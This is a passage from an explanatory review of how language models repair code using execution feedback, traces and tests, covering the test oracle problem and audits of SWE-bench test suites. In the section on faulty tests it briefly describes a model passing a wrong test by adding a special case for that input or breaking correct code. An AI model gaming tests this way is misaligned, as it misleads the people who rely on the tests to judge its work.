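In *Feedback Over Form*, McAndrews (2026) measured how much a repair loop depends on not changing programs that are already correct. The models had 1 to 3 billion parameters and ran on a laptop. When a program failed, the model received the problem, its program and Python's error report, for up to three rounds. Over five runs, Llama 3.2 3B improved from 46.7% to 57.3% on HumanEval and from 59.9% to 67.0% on MBPP. Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, which specialises in code, improved from 81.5% to 85.1% on HumanEval, so it solved far more of those problems without repair than Llama did with it.

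These scores come from a loop that stopped as soon as a program passed. McAndrews also ran it without that rule, so the model kept revising programs that were already correct. The table shows single runs on HumanEval's 164 problems. The net change is the number of programs fixed in a round minus the number broken.

| Model that writes and repairs | Correct first programs | Of these, later broken | Net change, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
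|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76 | 33 | −7 | −9 | −13 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 132 | 19 | −7 | −10 | 0 |

With the stopping rule, the same Llama loop went from 76 solved problems to 93. But the loop used the benchmark's grading tests to decide when to stop, and the visible tests available in real use would sometimes stop it too early.

Error messages helped most when they identified the fault. On HumanEval, the models fixed 50–67% of name errors but only 4–24% of wrong outputs, depending on the model and settings. Name errors were also fixed more often than wrong outputs on MBPP and in Arimbur's trials with larger models. But on two HumanEval problems, every model kept using the same nonexistent name in every run, even though the error report identified it.

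In the study, a search over different arrangements of models mostly led back to the simple loop of writing, running and repairing code. This supports the claim that more elaborate arrangements add little for small models. The evidence that feedback itself helps is weaker, because McAndrews compared the loop only with writing a single program. He did not give the models the same number of fresh attempts, or let them retry the coding problems without an error message.

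### Real variable values

When the message contains only a wrong output, the model has to work out where the calculation went wrong. If it traces the execution step by step without running the code, as in Self-Debugging's trace feedback, one wrong value can make the rest of the trace wrong. Adnan and Kuhn (2026) calculate in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* that a model that predicts each step correctly 98% of the time has only a 36% chance of getting all 50 steps of a run right (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36).

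Zhong, Wang and Shang (2024), in *Debug like a Human*, gave the model values from a real run. Their system, LDB (Large Language Model Debugger), imitates a programmer who pauses a program at several points to inspect its variables:

1. Software runs the program on a visible test that it failed.
2. It divides the run into basic blocks, which are stretches of code with one way in and one way out, and records the variables after each block.
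3. The model receives the request and the blocks, with the values before and after each one. It judges whether each block is correct and explains why.
4. The model rewrites the program using these verdicts. The loop repeats until the program passes the visible tests or has gone through ten rounds.

A loop in the program can produce a very long record, so LDB includes only some of the blocks when there are too many to fit.

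Zhong and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, Code Llama and StarCoder on HumanEval, MBPP and TransCoder. LDB had the highest score in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, but it beat the better of Self-Debugging's two variants, explanations and imagined traces, by only 0.2 to 1.8 points. On HumanEval, for example, GPT-3.5 solved 73.8% of problems at first, 81.1% with explanations and 82.9% with LDB, a gain of three problems over explanations. LDB also kept improving up to the tenth round, while Self-Debugging levelled off after two or three rounds, much like repeated sampling without feedback.

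LDB changes several things at once, because it supplies real values, divides the program into blocks and asks for a separate verdict on each. The division seems to matter, since showing the values after every line or every function worked less well than showing them after every block. The researchers suggest that a single line often means too little by itself for the model to judge it.

*Towards Effectively Leveraging Execution Traces for Program Repair with Code LLMs* (Haque, Babkin and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of the values more directly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tried to repair existing faulty programs given a failed test alone, the test with a real trace, or the test with a trace the model had predicted. The table gives the percentage of repairs that passed all tests.

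| Faulty programs and model | Failed test | Test and real trace | Test and imagined trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' Python, GPT-3.5 | 52.5 | 50.9 | 42.1 |
| Students' Python, GPT-4 | 79.1 | 73.7 | 71.5 |
| Java with inserted bugs, GPT-3.5 | 38.0 | 33.4 | 33.1 |
| Java with inserted bugs, GPT-4 | 49.3 | 51.1 | 49.2 |
| RunBugRun (Python), GPT-3.5 | 46.5 | 44.5 | 27.0 |
| RunBugRun (Python), GPT-4 | 52.9 | 55.8 | 60.2 |

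Real traces beat the failed test alone in only two of the six rows, both with GPT-4. Imagined traces did worst in five rows, but they did best in the last row, and the researchers could not explain why they did best there.

Long traces may be part of the problem. On the Java and RunBugRun programs, failed repairs tended to have longer traces than successful ones. This doesn't prove that length caused the failures, because harder bugs may also produce longer traces. A trial in which GPT-4 first condensed each trace gives better evidence. Prompts with the shortened trace had the highest or second-highest share of correct repairs in every row of the results.

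### What a trace can add

Adnan and Kuhn use information theory to describe the most that each kind of feedback could reveal about a bug. Suppose that one line L of a program is faulty. If 32 lines are equally likely, it takes log₂ 32 = 5 bits of information to identify it, and a pass-or-fail verdict b can supply at most one bit. The wrong output y determines the verdict, and the full trace τ determines the output, so

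I(L; b) ≤ I(L; y) ≤ I(L; τ)

where I(L; b) is the average number of bits by which b reduces the uncertainty about L. A trace can never contain less information than the output. But the formula doesn't show how much of that information a model can use, and a long trace may bury the important value.

One experiment tested four Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on problems they had failed to solve in five rounds of ordinary repair. In each case, the final program had run without crashing but produced the wrong output. The models then either wrote six new programs, or wrote one and repaired it up to five times with the variables' actual values added as comments beside the code.

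| Benchmark | Unsolved problems, four models together | Solved by fresh attempts | Solved with a trace of one failed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 1,014 | 227 | 299 |
| HumanEval | 40 | 20 | 21 |
| LiveCodeBench | 449 | 29 | 22 |

On BigCodeBench, a set of practical Python tasks, repairs with traces solved 29.5% of the problems and fresh attempts solved 22.4%. The paper's abstract gives 26.7% for traces, which doesn't match the counts in its results. The advantage of traces was greater for larger models. With 72 billion parameters, repairs with traces solved 58 problems and fresh attempts solved 34, compared with 93 and 84 at 7 billion. Traces also made the models less likely to resubmit the same program, which happened in 28% of ordinary repairs and 8% of repairs with a trace.

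These figures probably overstate how much the values helped. The models with traces started from a new program and also saw the failed test's input, expected output and actual output. Adnan and Kuhn did not rerun ordinary repair starting from a new program, so some of the gain may come from combining a new program with a normal error message.

On LiveCodeBench, traces made almost no difference even on the visible tests. The models passed all of those tests on 28.5% of the problems with a trace and 27.8% without one, so the lack of traces for hidden tests doesn't fully explain the poor result. Adnan and Kuhn suggest that contest programs more often fail because the algorithm is wrong, in which case the trace accurately shows the program following a bad plan. They did not classify the failures to check this.

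Showing the trace of one failed test worked better overall than showing the traces of all failed tests, and used fewer tokens. On BigCodeBench, one trace led to 299 solved problems, compared with 261 for all traces. This agrees with the results from condensed traces and suggests showing the trace of one short, relevant run. All the models in these trace experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and Adnan and Kuhn did not run LDB, so LDB's value for the models of late 2026 is unknown.

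### When an explanation helps or misleads

Explaining its own code may help a model use facts it already has, even though an explanation written from the code and an error message adds no new facts about the failure. In one example from Zhong and colleagues, the task was to write a function that checks whether a list is in ascending order and contains each number at most twice. The program rejected any list in which a number appeared more than once. Going through the program block by block, the model judged the order check correct, found the fault in the counting condition and changed the limit to two. Comparing a small piece of code with the request was enough to expose the mistake, as it was for the query about official languages in the 2023 experiments.

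An explanation adds little when it repeats the code in words, as with the C++ division bug, where both versions had the same description. McAndrews tested having a model diagnose the error before the repair. The setup with this step solved an average of 98.2 HumanEval problems, compared with 93.6 for the closest setup without it. The difference was not much larger than the variation between runs, and the setup with diagnosis also used prompts and settings chosen by an automated search.

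A wrong diagnosis can do more harm than an empty one because the model acts on it. In *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, critics' wrong diagnoses caused correct programs to break. GPT-4 never expressed doubt in the explanations that Olausson and colleagues studied, although many contained obvious errors, so a confident explanation isn't necessarily correct. Zhong and colleagues also blame misleading self-explanations for StarCoder's failure to improve on HumanEval with Self-Debugging. Its score fell from 39.0% to 38.4%, but a difference of one problem is weak evidence of harm.

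The most useful explanations make claims that you can check by running the program, such as "the sorted list is [3, 5, 5]". If the model has a value wrong, comparing it with the real value exposes the error before it leads to a bad repair. Running the program can't check a claim about what the requester wants, such as that duplicates should count separately.

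## Why correct tests are hard to write: theory and audits of test suites

A computer can generate thousands of lists in under a second to test a function that returns the second-largest number, but someone still has to know the correct result for each list. Barr, Harman and colleagues call this the test oracle problem in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. They collected 694 publications on test oracles and related topics from 1978 to 2012. By then, researchers had worked on generating test inputs automatically for nearly four decades and had made many advances, but none solved the problem of checking the outputs.

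Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* describes the extreme case. It calls a program non-testable if it has no oracle, or if working out the right output is too difficult in practice. This isn't rare, because people often write a program to find an answer they don't know.

Barr and colleagues define two ideals by comparing a real oracle, D, with an imaginary one, G, that is always right. D(a) means that D accepts run a of the program, and G(a) means that the run is correct.

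D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a)

D is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a)

A sound oracle accepts only correct runs, so it never misses a bug in a run it judges. A complete oracle accepts every correct run, so it never raises a false alarm. An oracle can easily be made sound by rejecting every run, or complete by accepting every run, but it generally can't be both.

Even with a perfect oracle, passing a finite set of tests wouldn't guarantee that a program is correct. A function of two 32-bit whole numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and checking a billion pairs per second would take about 585 years. A program can pass any smaller set of tests and still be wrong on other inputs, like the MBPP function that recognised only the Woodall number 383.

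Without an automatic oracle, a person has to judge the output, and people disagree. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 35 professional developers judged 189 program repairs, with five judgements for each repair. All five agreed on only 118. The developers did not maintain the programs, so they had to infer part of what the code was meant to do.

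### Six ways a test can go wrong

A test of the second-largest function could have any of these defects:

- Miscalculated output. The test expects 4 for [4, 9, 7].
- Invalid input. The test uses the list [5], which has no second-largest number, and expects a particular result.
- Unstated requirement. The test expects the number's position in the list as well, which the requester never mentioned.
- Overly strict check. The requester wants a clear error message for short lists, and the test accepts only one exact wording.
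- Too few cases. The only test is [4, 9, 7], so it can't distinguish between the two ways of treating duplicates.
- Unstable result. The test gives the function one millisecond to finish, so the verdict depends on how busy the computer is.

A test suite with too few cases misses bugs. The other defects mostly cause false alarms, although a miscalculated expected output can also happen to match the output of a wrong program.

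One MBPP task asks for a function "to count the most common words in a dictionary" without saying how many, but its tests expect the top four. A program that returns every word with its count would be a reasonable answer, but it would fail. When Austin and colleagues let people give the model hints, a person who had read the tests told it to sort the output, reverse it and keep four words, and the model then solved the task. Showing the model a test can therefore fill a gap in the request, but if the test stays hidden, it will reject reasonable programs.

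Austin and colleagues also edited part of MBPP by hand to remove such problems. In a sample of 100 tasks, they changed the description of 56 and the tests of 30. Their largest model solved 63% of the original tasks and 79% of the edited ones, though this gain combines the effects of clearer descriptions and better tests.

They then examined 38 tasks that a model had solved in only one of the two versions. Fourteen had edited tests, one of them with two kinds of edit:

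- Six edits changed how the test called the function or the form of the result, such as a list instead of text that looks like a list.
- Four dealt with decimal numbers, which computers store approximately. In Python, for example, 0.1 + 0.2 is not exactly equal to 0.3.
- Two removed a required order where the order didn't matter.
- Two added a test case.
- One corrected an error in a test.

The sample is small, but it suggests that outright mistakes are less common than tests that reject acceptable answers.

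Another MBPP task had too few test cases to catch a bug. The program must remove the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. The three tests remove "l" from "hello", "a" from "abcda" and "P" from "PHP". Each character occurs twice, so a program that deletes every occurrence passes. All the solutions that Austin and colleagues sampled from their best model deleted every occurrence. A test with "l" in "hellolloll" exposed the mistake.

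Tests are often unstable because of the computer they run on. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail because of the operating system or the version of Python. The software that records the results can also be at fault. Wu and colleagues describe an older repair experiment on PHP in which the patched interpreter was used to help check the results of its own tests.

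### Substitutes for expected outputs

A tester can sometimes check an output without knowing the exact answer. Barr and colleagues call such a check a partial oracle, because it can give a pass or fail result for only some runs.

A property is a condition that every correct output must meet. For example, if a function is supposed to return the second-largest number in a list, its output must be in the list, and at least one other item must be as large or larger. Testing these two properties catches a function that returns the average, but a function that returns the smallest number always passes.

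A metamorphic relation connects the outputs for two related inputs. For a function that returns the second-largest number in a list, shuffling the list should leave the output unchanged, and adding 10 to every item should raise it by 10. For a route planner on two-way roads, the shortest distance from A to B should equal the shortest distance from B to A, and a test can check this without knowing the correct distance. But a planner that doubles every distance also passes. Similarly, `sorted(xs)[-2]` and `sorted(set(xs))[-2]` both satisfy the two list relations, so the relations don't show which one the requester wants.

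When a trusted program for the same task exists, the tester can run it and the program under test on the same inputs and look for differences. This works well if the two are meant to behave identically, as in the translation problems that Chen and colleagues used for Self-Debugging. Otherwise, a difference may come from an unusual choice in the trusted program.

Wu and colleagues tried this method on 638 repairs of Java bugs, of which researchers had earlier labelled 381 as wrong and 257 as correct. Randomly generated tests exposed differences from the reference in 274 of the repairs labelled wrong and 16 of those labelled correct. Ten of those 16 labels were mistaken, and the other six differences were false alarms, caused partly by invalid inputs and peculiarities of the reference. Someone still had to examine the differences to tell the mistaken labels from the false alarms.

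Mutation testing measures how well a set of tests detects faults. The tester makes small changes to a correct program and counts how many of the altered versions, called mutants, fail the tests. For example, suppose the program is `sorted(xs)[-2]` and the only test is the list [4, 9, 7], with expected output 7. Changing −2 to −1 makes the program return 9, so the test catches it. Changing −2 to 1 makes it return the second-smallest item, which in a list of three is also the second-largest, so this mutant survives. Adding the list [4, 9, 7, 1] as a test exposes it, because the mutant returns 4 instead of 7.

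Some mutants behave exactly like the original, and no valid test can catch them. Mutation testing also assumes that the original program is correct. If the requester wants the second-largest distinct value, tests based on `sorted(xs)[-2]` could catch every faulty mutant and still enforce the wrong treatment of duplicates.

### Enlarging HumanEval and MBPP

EvalPlus, the method introduced in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, combines several of these techniques to produce HumanEval+ and MBPP+. According to Wu and colleagues, a language model writes some new inputs, and software creates more by altering existing ones. Conditions called contracts filter out invalid inputs, and a reference solution supplies the expected outputs. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) report an 80-fold increase in the number of tests.

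*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that EvalPlus can alter an input by removing or repeating a random item in a list. Repeating the 5 in [5, 3] would produce [5, 5, 3], for which the two readings of the second-largest request give different answers, 5 and 3. A contract could exclude [5, 5], which has no second distinct value. But the expected answer for [5, 5, 3] would come from the reference solution, so its programmer's reading of the request would become the standard.

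HumanEval pass rates fell by up to 28.9% under the larger test set, which is good evidence that the original tests missed many bugs. It is less clear how many of the newly rejected programs were reasonable answers to an ambiguous request. HumanEval functions are short and self-contained, so their tests are much easier to expand than those for a whole codebase.

### Audits of SWE-bench

SWE-bench takes its tests for each problem from the code change that originally fixed it. Developers wrote those tests mainly to confirm their own fix, so the tests may miss other bugs or reject other valid fixes. Several audits in 2025 and 2026 looked for one or both of these defects. UTBoost and SWE-ABS focus on weak tests, while *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) looks for overly strict ones. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI reviewed SWE-bench Verified and then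 SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks.

The table shows the share of tasks with each kind of defect. "Too strict" includes tests that enforce unstated requirements. A dash means the audit did not measure the defect.

| Audit | Tasks examined | Tests too weak | Tests too strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, UTBoost | 300 in SWE-bench Lite | 7.7% | – |
| Yu and colleagues, UTBoost | 500 in Verified | 5.2% | – |
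| Yu and colleagues, SWE-ABS | 500 in Verified | 50.2% | – |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 difficult tasks in Verified | – | 54.3% |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | 731 in Pro | 4.1% or 9.4%, depending on the reviewers | No separate figure |
| Aggarwal and Hu | 500 in Verified | – | 23% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | 731 in Pro | – | 35% |

These shares depend heavily on how the researchers chose the tasks and how hard they looked for defects.

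#### Wrong patches that pass

UTBoost used GPT-4o to write new tests, then ran them on the human fix and on coding agents' patches that had passed the benchmark. When the results differed, two of the researchers checked whether the original tests were inadequate. In one task, a function that fits a curve to data had to handle missing values in x and y, and the original test had missing values in both. One agent's patch removed the missing values from x and y separately and stopped with an error if the remaining lists had different lengths. It passed the original test but failed when only x had a missing value.

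The method also exposed a bug in the benchmark's program for reading test logs, which sometimes mistook a message such as "Regression for #9362" for the name of a test. Fixing the bug revealed 79 wrongly accepted patches in Verified, nearly as many as the 92 that the new tests caught. UTBoost can only examine tasks that at least one agent has apparently solved, so it may miss weak tests in other tasks.

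SWE-ABS searched more aggressively, using GPT-5 to write tests for relevant code that the existing tests never ran. It then had the model create mutants that passed the tests but behaved wrongly, and wrote further tests to catch them. GPT-5's initial tests exposed wrongly accepted patches in 190 of the 500 tasks. Covering more code raised this to only 198, since a test can run a faulty line without checking what the line gets wrong. Adding the tests written to catch mutants raised it to 251.

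UTBoost's tests rejected 105 of the 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents. SWE-ABS's tests rejected 2,184 of the same patches, which lowered the top agent's score from 78.8% to 62.2%. The large difference suggests that UTBoost's estimate of 5.2% seriously understated how often the tests in Verified were too weak.

Some of the 2,184 rejections are debatable, though. In one task, developers wanted a database tool to pass the user's password to another program in a different way. The human fix converted the password to text first, but 25 patches that omitted this step passed until SWE-ABS added a test with a non-text password. Yu and colleagues' summary of the request doesn't mention such passwords, so a developer might reasonably consider handling them an unstated requirement.

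Manual inspection found that the new tests for 53 tasks required particular details of the human fix, and the researchers corrected those tests before calculating the final result. If the 53 tasks are left out, the number of rejected patches falls from 2,184 to 1,683, which is still about 15% of the total.

Wu and colleagues report that another audit, PatchDiff, found suspicious differences from the human fix in 260 of 877 accepted patches. Reviewers examined 77 of these patches and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51. It would therefore be a mistake to count every difference as a bug or every undecided patch as correct.

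#### Correct patches that fail

OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Verified covered 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers examined each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, including tests that enforced implementation details in 35.5% of the tasks and tests for unrequested features in 18.8%.

For example, one task was to add variable types to the diagrams that a tool draws of programs. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentions. A patch that produces the right diagrams with a differently named function fails before the tests start. In another task, the description reports one fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also cover two others that the developers fixed at the same time.

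The 59.4% describes only the difficult tasks sampled. It corresponds to 82 tasks, so at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed. OpenAI had created Verified by having three experts check each task for these problems, so careful human review evidently isn't enough to remove them.

Passing an overly strict test can also be a sign of prior knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't specify. In its written reasoning, the model referred to the software version that introduced the parameter, so it probably knew about the parameter from its training.

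OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a similar audit. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, while software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. The engineers more often identified weak tests as a problem. Only flagged tasks were reviewed closely, so the audit could have missed defects in the other 445.

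Aggarwal and Hu gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, only the task description and the tests. A task counted as too strict if both models predicted that its tests would reject some reasonable fix. Among tasks already known to be too strict or sound, the pair flagged 89% of the overly strict ones and 4% of the sound ones. These were fairly clear cases, though, and all the sound ones came from Verified, so the error rate on Pro is unknown.

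In one flagged task, a web form crashed when someone submitted a very large year. The task, as described, was to fix the crash, but the test accepts only the text "0-0-0" as the result. A patch that returned the submitted date, as the form already did for other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test.

To check the flags, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude loosen the tests for 108 flagged tasks. The new tests still had to reject the unfixed code and accept both the human fix and the patches that had passed before. Of 2,186 previously failed patches, 61% passed the new tests. Loosening any test makes it easier to pass, so they also made Claude loosen the tests for 79 tasks that neither model had flagged. On those tasks, 29% of 417 previously failed patches passed, mostly on five tasks.

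Claude received neutral instructions and could leave the tests alone. It changed no tests in the unflagged group, while in the flagged group 49% of the failed patches passed after its changes. This is fairly strong evidence that the original tests rejected many valid patches. But Claude was also one of the two judges, and some loosened tests may accept wrong patches, so Aggarwal and Hu treat the resulting gain of 33 to 60 solved tasks per agent as an upper limit.

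An audit in *SWEPatchTest* (2026) suggests that test quality varies greatly between benchmarks. A language model scored each task's official tests from 0 to 100 on how strong they were and how well they avoided depending on implementation details. The tests scored at least 80 for 63% of tasks in SWE-bench Pro (461 of 731), 93% in SWE-bench Multilingual (278 of 300) and 97% in DeepSWE (110 of 113). The cut-off of 80 is arbitrary, but it was the same for all three benchmarks.

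SWE-ABS lowered the scores of the top 30 agents on Verified by 14.6 percentage points on average. Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests would raise scores by about 9 points for the median agent. Wrong passes and wrong failures can therefore partly cancel out in a benchmark score, even when many verdicts are wrong. They don't cancel out in a repair loop, because each verdict determines what the model does next.

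### What faulty tests do to a repair loop

Weak tests end the loop too early, as they would have for 212 of the 488 failed programs in Jha's experiment. Allowing more attempts doesn't solve this. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of being correct and a 10% chance of being wrong but passing the visible tests. If the loop stops at the first pass, one-third of the programs it accepts will be wrong, however many attempts it allows. On a harder problem, where the chance of a correct program is 2% and the chance of a wrong one passing is still 10%, five-sixths of the accepted programs will be wrong. Extra attempts mostly add accepted programs for hard problems, so these programs may be less reliable than those accepted earlier.

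Wu and colleagues describe a study of two older repair systems, SPR and Prophet, in which wrong repairs that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Letting the systems consider more kinds of repair could make them find fewer correct ones, because they reached a wrong repair that passed the tests before they reached a correct one. Language models don't search for repairs in the same way, so these ratios may not apply to them.

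Correct tests for a bug can also be insufficient in a large codebase. Wu and colleagues report another study in which models could see the benchmark's own tests for the bug while repairing their patches. Some of the patches passed those tests but broke features covered by tests the models couldn't see.

False alarms keep the repair loop going when it should stop. The damage depends on what is wrong with the test. If the model can see that a test requires "0-0-0", it can return that text, which may be harmless. If a test wrongly expects 4 as the second-largest number in [4, 9, 7], the model can pass only by breaking a correct program or adding a special case for that list. A test with an invalid input may lead the model to add code for a situation that never occurs. If the model learns only that the test failed, it may change parts of the program that were right.

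Tests copied from a program's current behaviour can protect features that already work, but as Wu and colleagues point out, they can also preserve the fault that the repair is supposed to remove.

An unstable test may cause the repair loop to try to fix a bug that doesn't exist, or to accept a faulty program after a lucky run. Even when each test is rarely unstable, the risk adds up across many tests. If ten tests each independently fail a correct program 5% of the time, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Rerunning a failed test before changing the code can expose instability, but it won't reveal a test that is wrong every time.

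Adding tests therefore has a drawback as well as a benefit. For a fixed set of programs, an extra test can reduce the number of missed bugs but cannot make a rejected program pass. If each test independently has a 2% chance of rejecting a correct program, a set of 50 will reject it about 64% of the time. A few carefully checked tests may be more useful to a repair loop than many doubtful ones.

A repair loop could also compare each failed test with the request before changing the program. Aggarwal and Hu's results suggest that recent models can recognise many overly strict human-written tests from the text alone. Aggarwal and Hu did not try this inside a repair loop, where the model would also have to leave a correct program unchanged when it fails a faulty test.

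## Experiments with tests the model writes itself

Most people who ask a model for a program don't supply tests. The model can write its own, but it then faces the oracle problem: it has to determine the correct outputs from the request alone.

*Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the tests a model writes for its own code are wrong and how the errors affect repair. This Chen group is not the one that developed Self-Debugging. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench. For each problem, the model wrote a program and ten tests from the description. If the program failed any test, the model received feedback and revised it, for up to two rounds. In some runs the feedback was only that the program was wrong, and in others it also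 included the failed test's input, the expected output and the actual output or error message.

### How good the tests were

On HumanEval, 97.6% of GPT-4o's test inputs were valid and 89.8% of its expected outputs were right, but only 59.1% of its sets of ten tests had no wrong expected outputs. That figure was 56.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 44.5% for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, which did worst.

GPT-4o's errors tend to occur in the same sets. All ten outputs were right in 59% of sets, compared with the 34% or so (0.898¹⁰) expected if errors were independent. A set of ten has about one wrong output on average, but the 41% of sets with errors average about two and a half. One likely cause is that a model that misreads a request makes the same mistake in several tests. Some problems may also have outputs that are hard to calculate without running code.

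A single wrong expected output in the tests is enough to make them reject a correct program. On HumanEval+, GPT-4o wrote 144 correct programs and 20 wrong ones. Its own tests rejected 55 of the correct programs and 16 of the wrong ones, so more than three-quarters of the programs sent for repair were already correct.

### What happened to the programs

When the researchers supplied correct tests, all four models generally improved. The table shows the percentage of problems the models solved when they used their own tests, before repair and after two rounds of repair. The last column gives the results when the model saw the program's variable values but no pass-or-fail verdict.

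| Benchmark and model | First program | Verdict only | Verdict and details | Variable values, no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, GPT-4o | 87.8 | 86.6 | 85.4 | 88.4 |
| HumanEval+, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0 | 86.6 | 79.3 | 87.2 |
| HumanEval+, Llama 3 70B | 73.8 | 69.5 | 67.1 | 74.4 |
| HumanEval+, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7 | 79.3 | 75.6 | 82.3 |
| MBPP+, GPT-4o | 76.5 | 77.5 | 76.5 | 79.1 |
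| MBPP+, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.0 | 76.2 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| MBPP+, Llama 3 70B | 71.2 | 68.3 | 63.8 | 69.6 |
| MBPP+, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 70.6 | 69.8 | 69.0 | 72.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o | 46.0 | 49.1 | 48.0 | 47.6 |
| LiveCodeBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.8 | 55.8 | 49.3 | 56.4 |
| LiveCodeBench, Llama 3 70B | 30.2 | 27.8 | 27.8 | 30.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 35.8 | 34.7 | 32.0 | 36.4 |

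Adding details to the verdict lowered the score in eleven of the twelve rows and left it unchanged in the other. In the 2023 Self-Debugging experiments, which used correct tests, the same kind of detail raised the score in all seven comparisons. A model given a wrong verdict can still reread its program and find no fault, but a wrong expected output gives it a specific wrong result to aim for.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on HumanEval+ show how large the difference can be. Its tests flagged 62 correct programs and 14 wrong ones. After one round with details, it had 13 fewer correct programs, so it must have broken between 13 and 27 of the 62, depending on how many of the 14 wrong ones it repaired. With only the verdict, it had one fewer, so it broke at most 15.

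An example in the paper shows how the details of a failed test can mislead even when the program is wrong. The task is to shift a number's digits to the right in a circle, but to reverse them if the shift is greater than the number of digits. For 12345 and a shift of 6, the program correctly returns "54321", but the model's test expects "51234", ignoring the reversal rule. The program's actual bug is that it also reverses the digits when the shift is exactly 5, which this test doesn't check. The verdict that the program is wrong is therefore correct only by luck, and the details would lead the model to remove the correct reversal code.

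### Why the same tests can help or harm

The effect of one repair round depends on how many programs were correct to begin with. Let p be the share of correct first programs, t the share of wrong programs that the tests flag, and f the share of correct programs that they flag. Let r be the chance that the model repairs a flagged wrong program, and b the chance that it breaks a flagged correct one. Wrong programs that the tests flag make up (1 − p)·t of the total, and the model repairs a fraction r of them. Correct programs that the tests flag make up p·f, and the model breaks a fraction b of those. So

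net change = (1 − p)·t·r − p·f·b

This is the earlier formula for repair without a stopping test, with α = t·r and β = f·b.

Suppose the tests flag 90% of wrong programs and 40% of correct ones, and the model repairs 20% of the flagged wrong programs and breaks 20% of the flagged correct ones. If 90% of the initial programs are correct, a round of repair fixes 1.8% of all programs and breaks 7.2%, so accuracy falls by 5.4 percentage points. If only 30% are correct, it fixes 12.6% and breaks 2.4%, so accuracy rises by 10.2 points. The gains and losses balance when about 69% of the initial programs are correct.

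Chen, Tao and colleagues report label counts for LiveCodeBench, from which t and f can be calculated for each difficulty level. The table gives percentages for GPT-4o and the change in its score after one round.

| Difficulty | Correct first programs (p) | Wrong programs flagged (t) | Correct programs flagged (f) | Change, verdict only | Change, with details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 89.3 | 82 | 63 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
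| Medium | 33.1 | 97 | 85 | +8.0 | +2.9 |
| Hard | 6.0 | 97 | 100 | 0.0 | +2.6 |

False alarms were more common on medium problems than on easy ones, so better tests can't explain the larger gain. The gain was larger because more of the flagged programs were actually wrong. On easy problems, flagged correct programs made up 56.6% of the total and flagged wrong ones 8.8%, so GPT-4o had to be at least 6.4 times as likely to repair a wrong program as to break a correct one to avoid a net loss. On medium problems, flagged correct programs made up 28.0% and flagged wrong ones 64.6%, so GPT-4o could achieve a net gain even if it was twice as likely to break a correct program as to repair a wrong one.

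According to the paper's text, more correct programs than wrong ones failed the tests on medium and hard problems. The paper's chart shows the opposite for all four models. The two terms seem to be swapped in the text, because the explanation that follows fits the chart.

The eight-point gain on medium problems is weaker evidence for self-written tests than it looks. About 93% of GPT-4o's programs for those problems failed the tests, so nearly every verdict amounted to an instruction to try again, and some of the gain may have come simply from having another attempt. On hard problems, all seven correct programs failed the tests. GPT-4o made no net gain there when given only the verdict, which suggests that it could repair few hard programs even when told they were wrong.

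When GPT-4o saw only the verdict, it usually didn't break correct programs that had been reported as wrong. On easy problems it was told that 104 programs were wrong, though 90 of them were correct, and it finished with one more correct program than it started with. Since only 14 of the programs were actually wrong, it can have broken at most 13 of the 90. Llama 3 70B was much more easily misled. When it saw details as well as the verdict, its score on easy problems fell by 15.7 points in one round.

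The formula also means that a better model needs better tests. As p rises, there are fewer wrong programs to repair and more correct ones to break, so tests that once helped can start to do harm unless f or b falls.

### Variable values without a verdict

In the runs with variable values, the researchers tried to keep the useful part of a self-written test, its input, and discard the unreliable part, its expected output. They ran the program on that input and recorded the variables before and after each block of code, as LDB does. The model saw this record but not the expected output or whether the program had passed, so it had to decide for itself whether the program met the request.

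This method scored highest of the three kinds of feedback in ten of the table's twelve rows and tied for highest in another. It improved on the first program's score in nine rows, compared with two for the verdict alone and one for the verdict with details. After two rounds, the average score over the three benchmarks rose by 1.6 points for GPT-4o and 0.9 for Qwen2.5-Coder, but fell by 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.2 for Llama.

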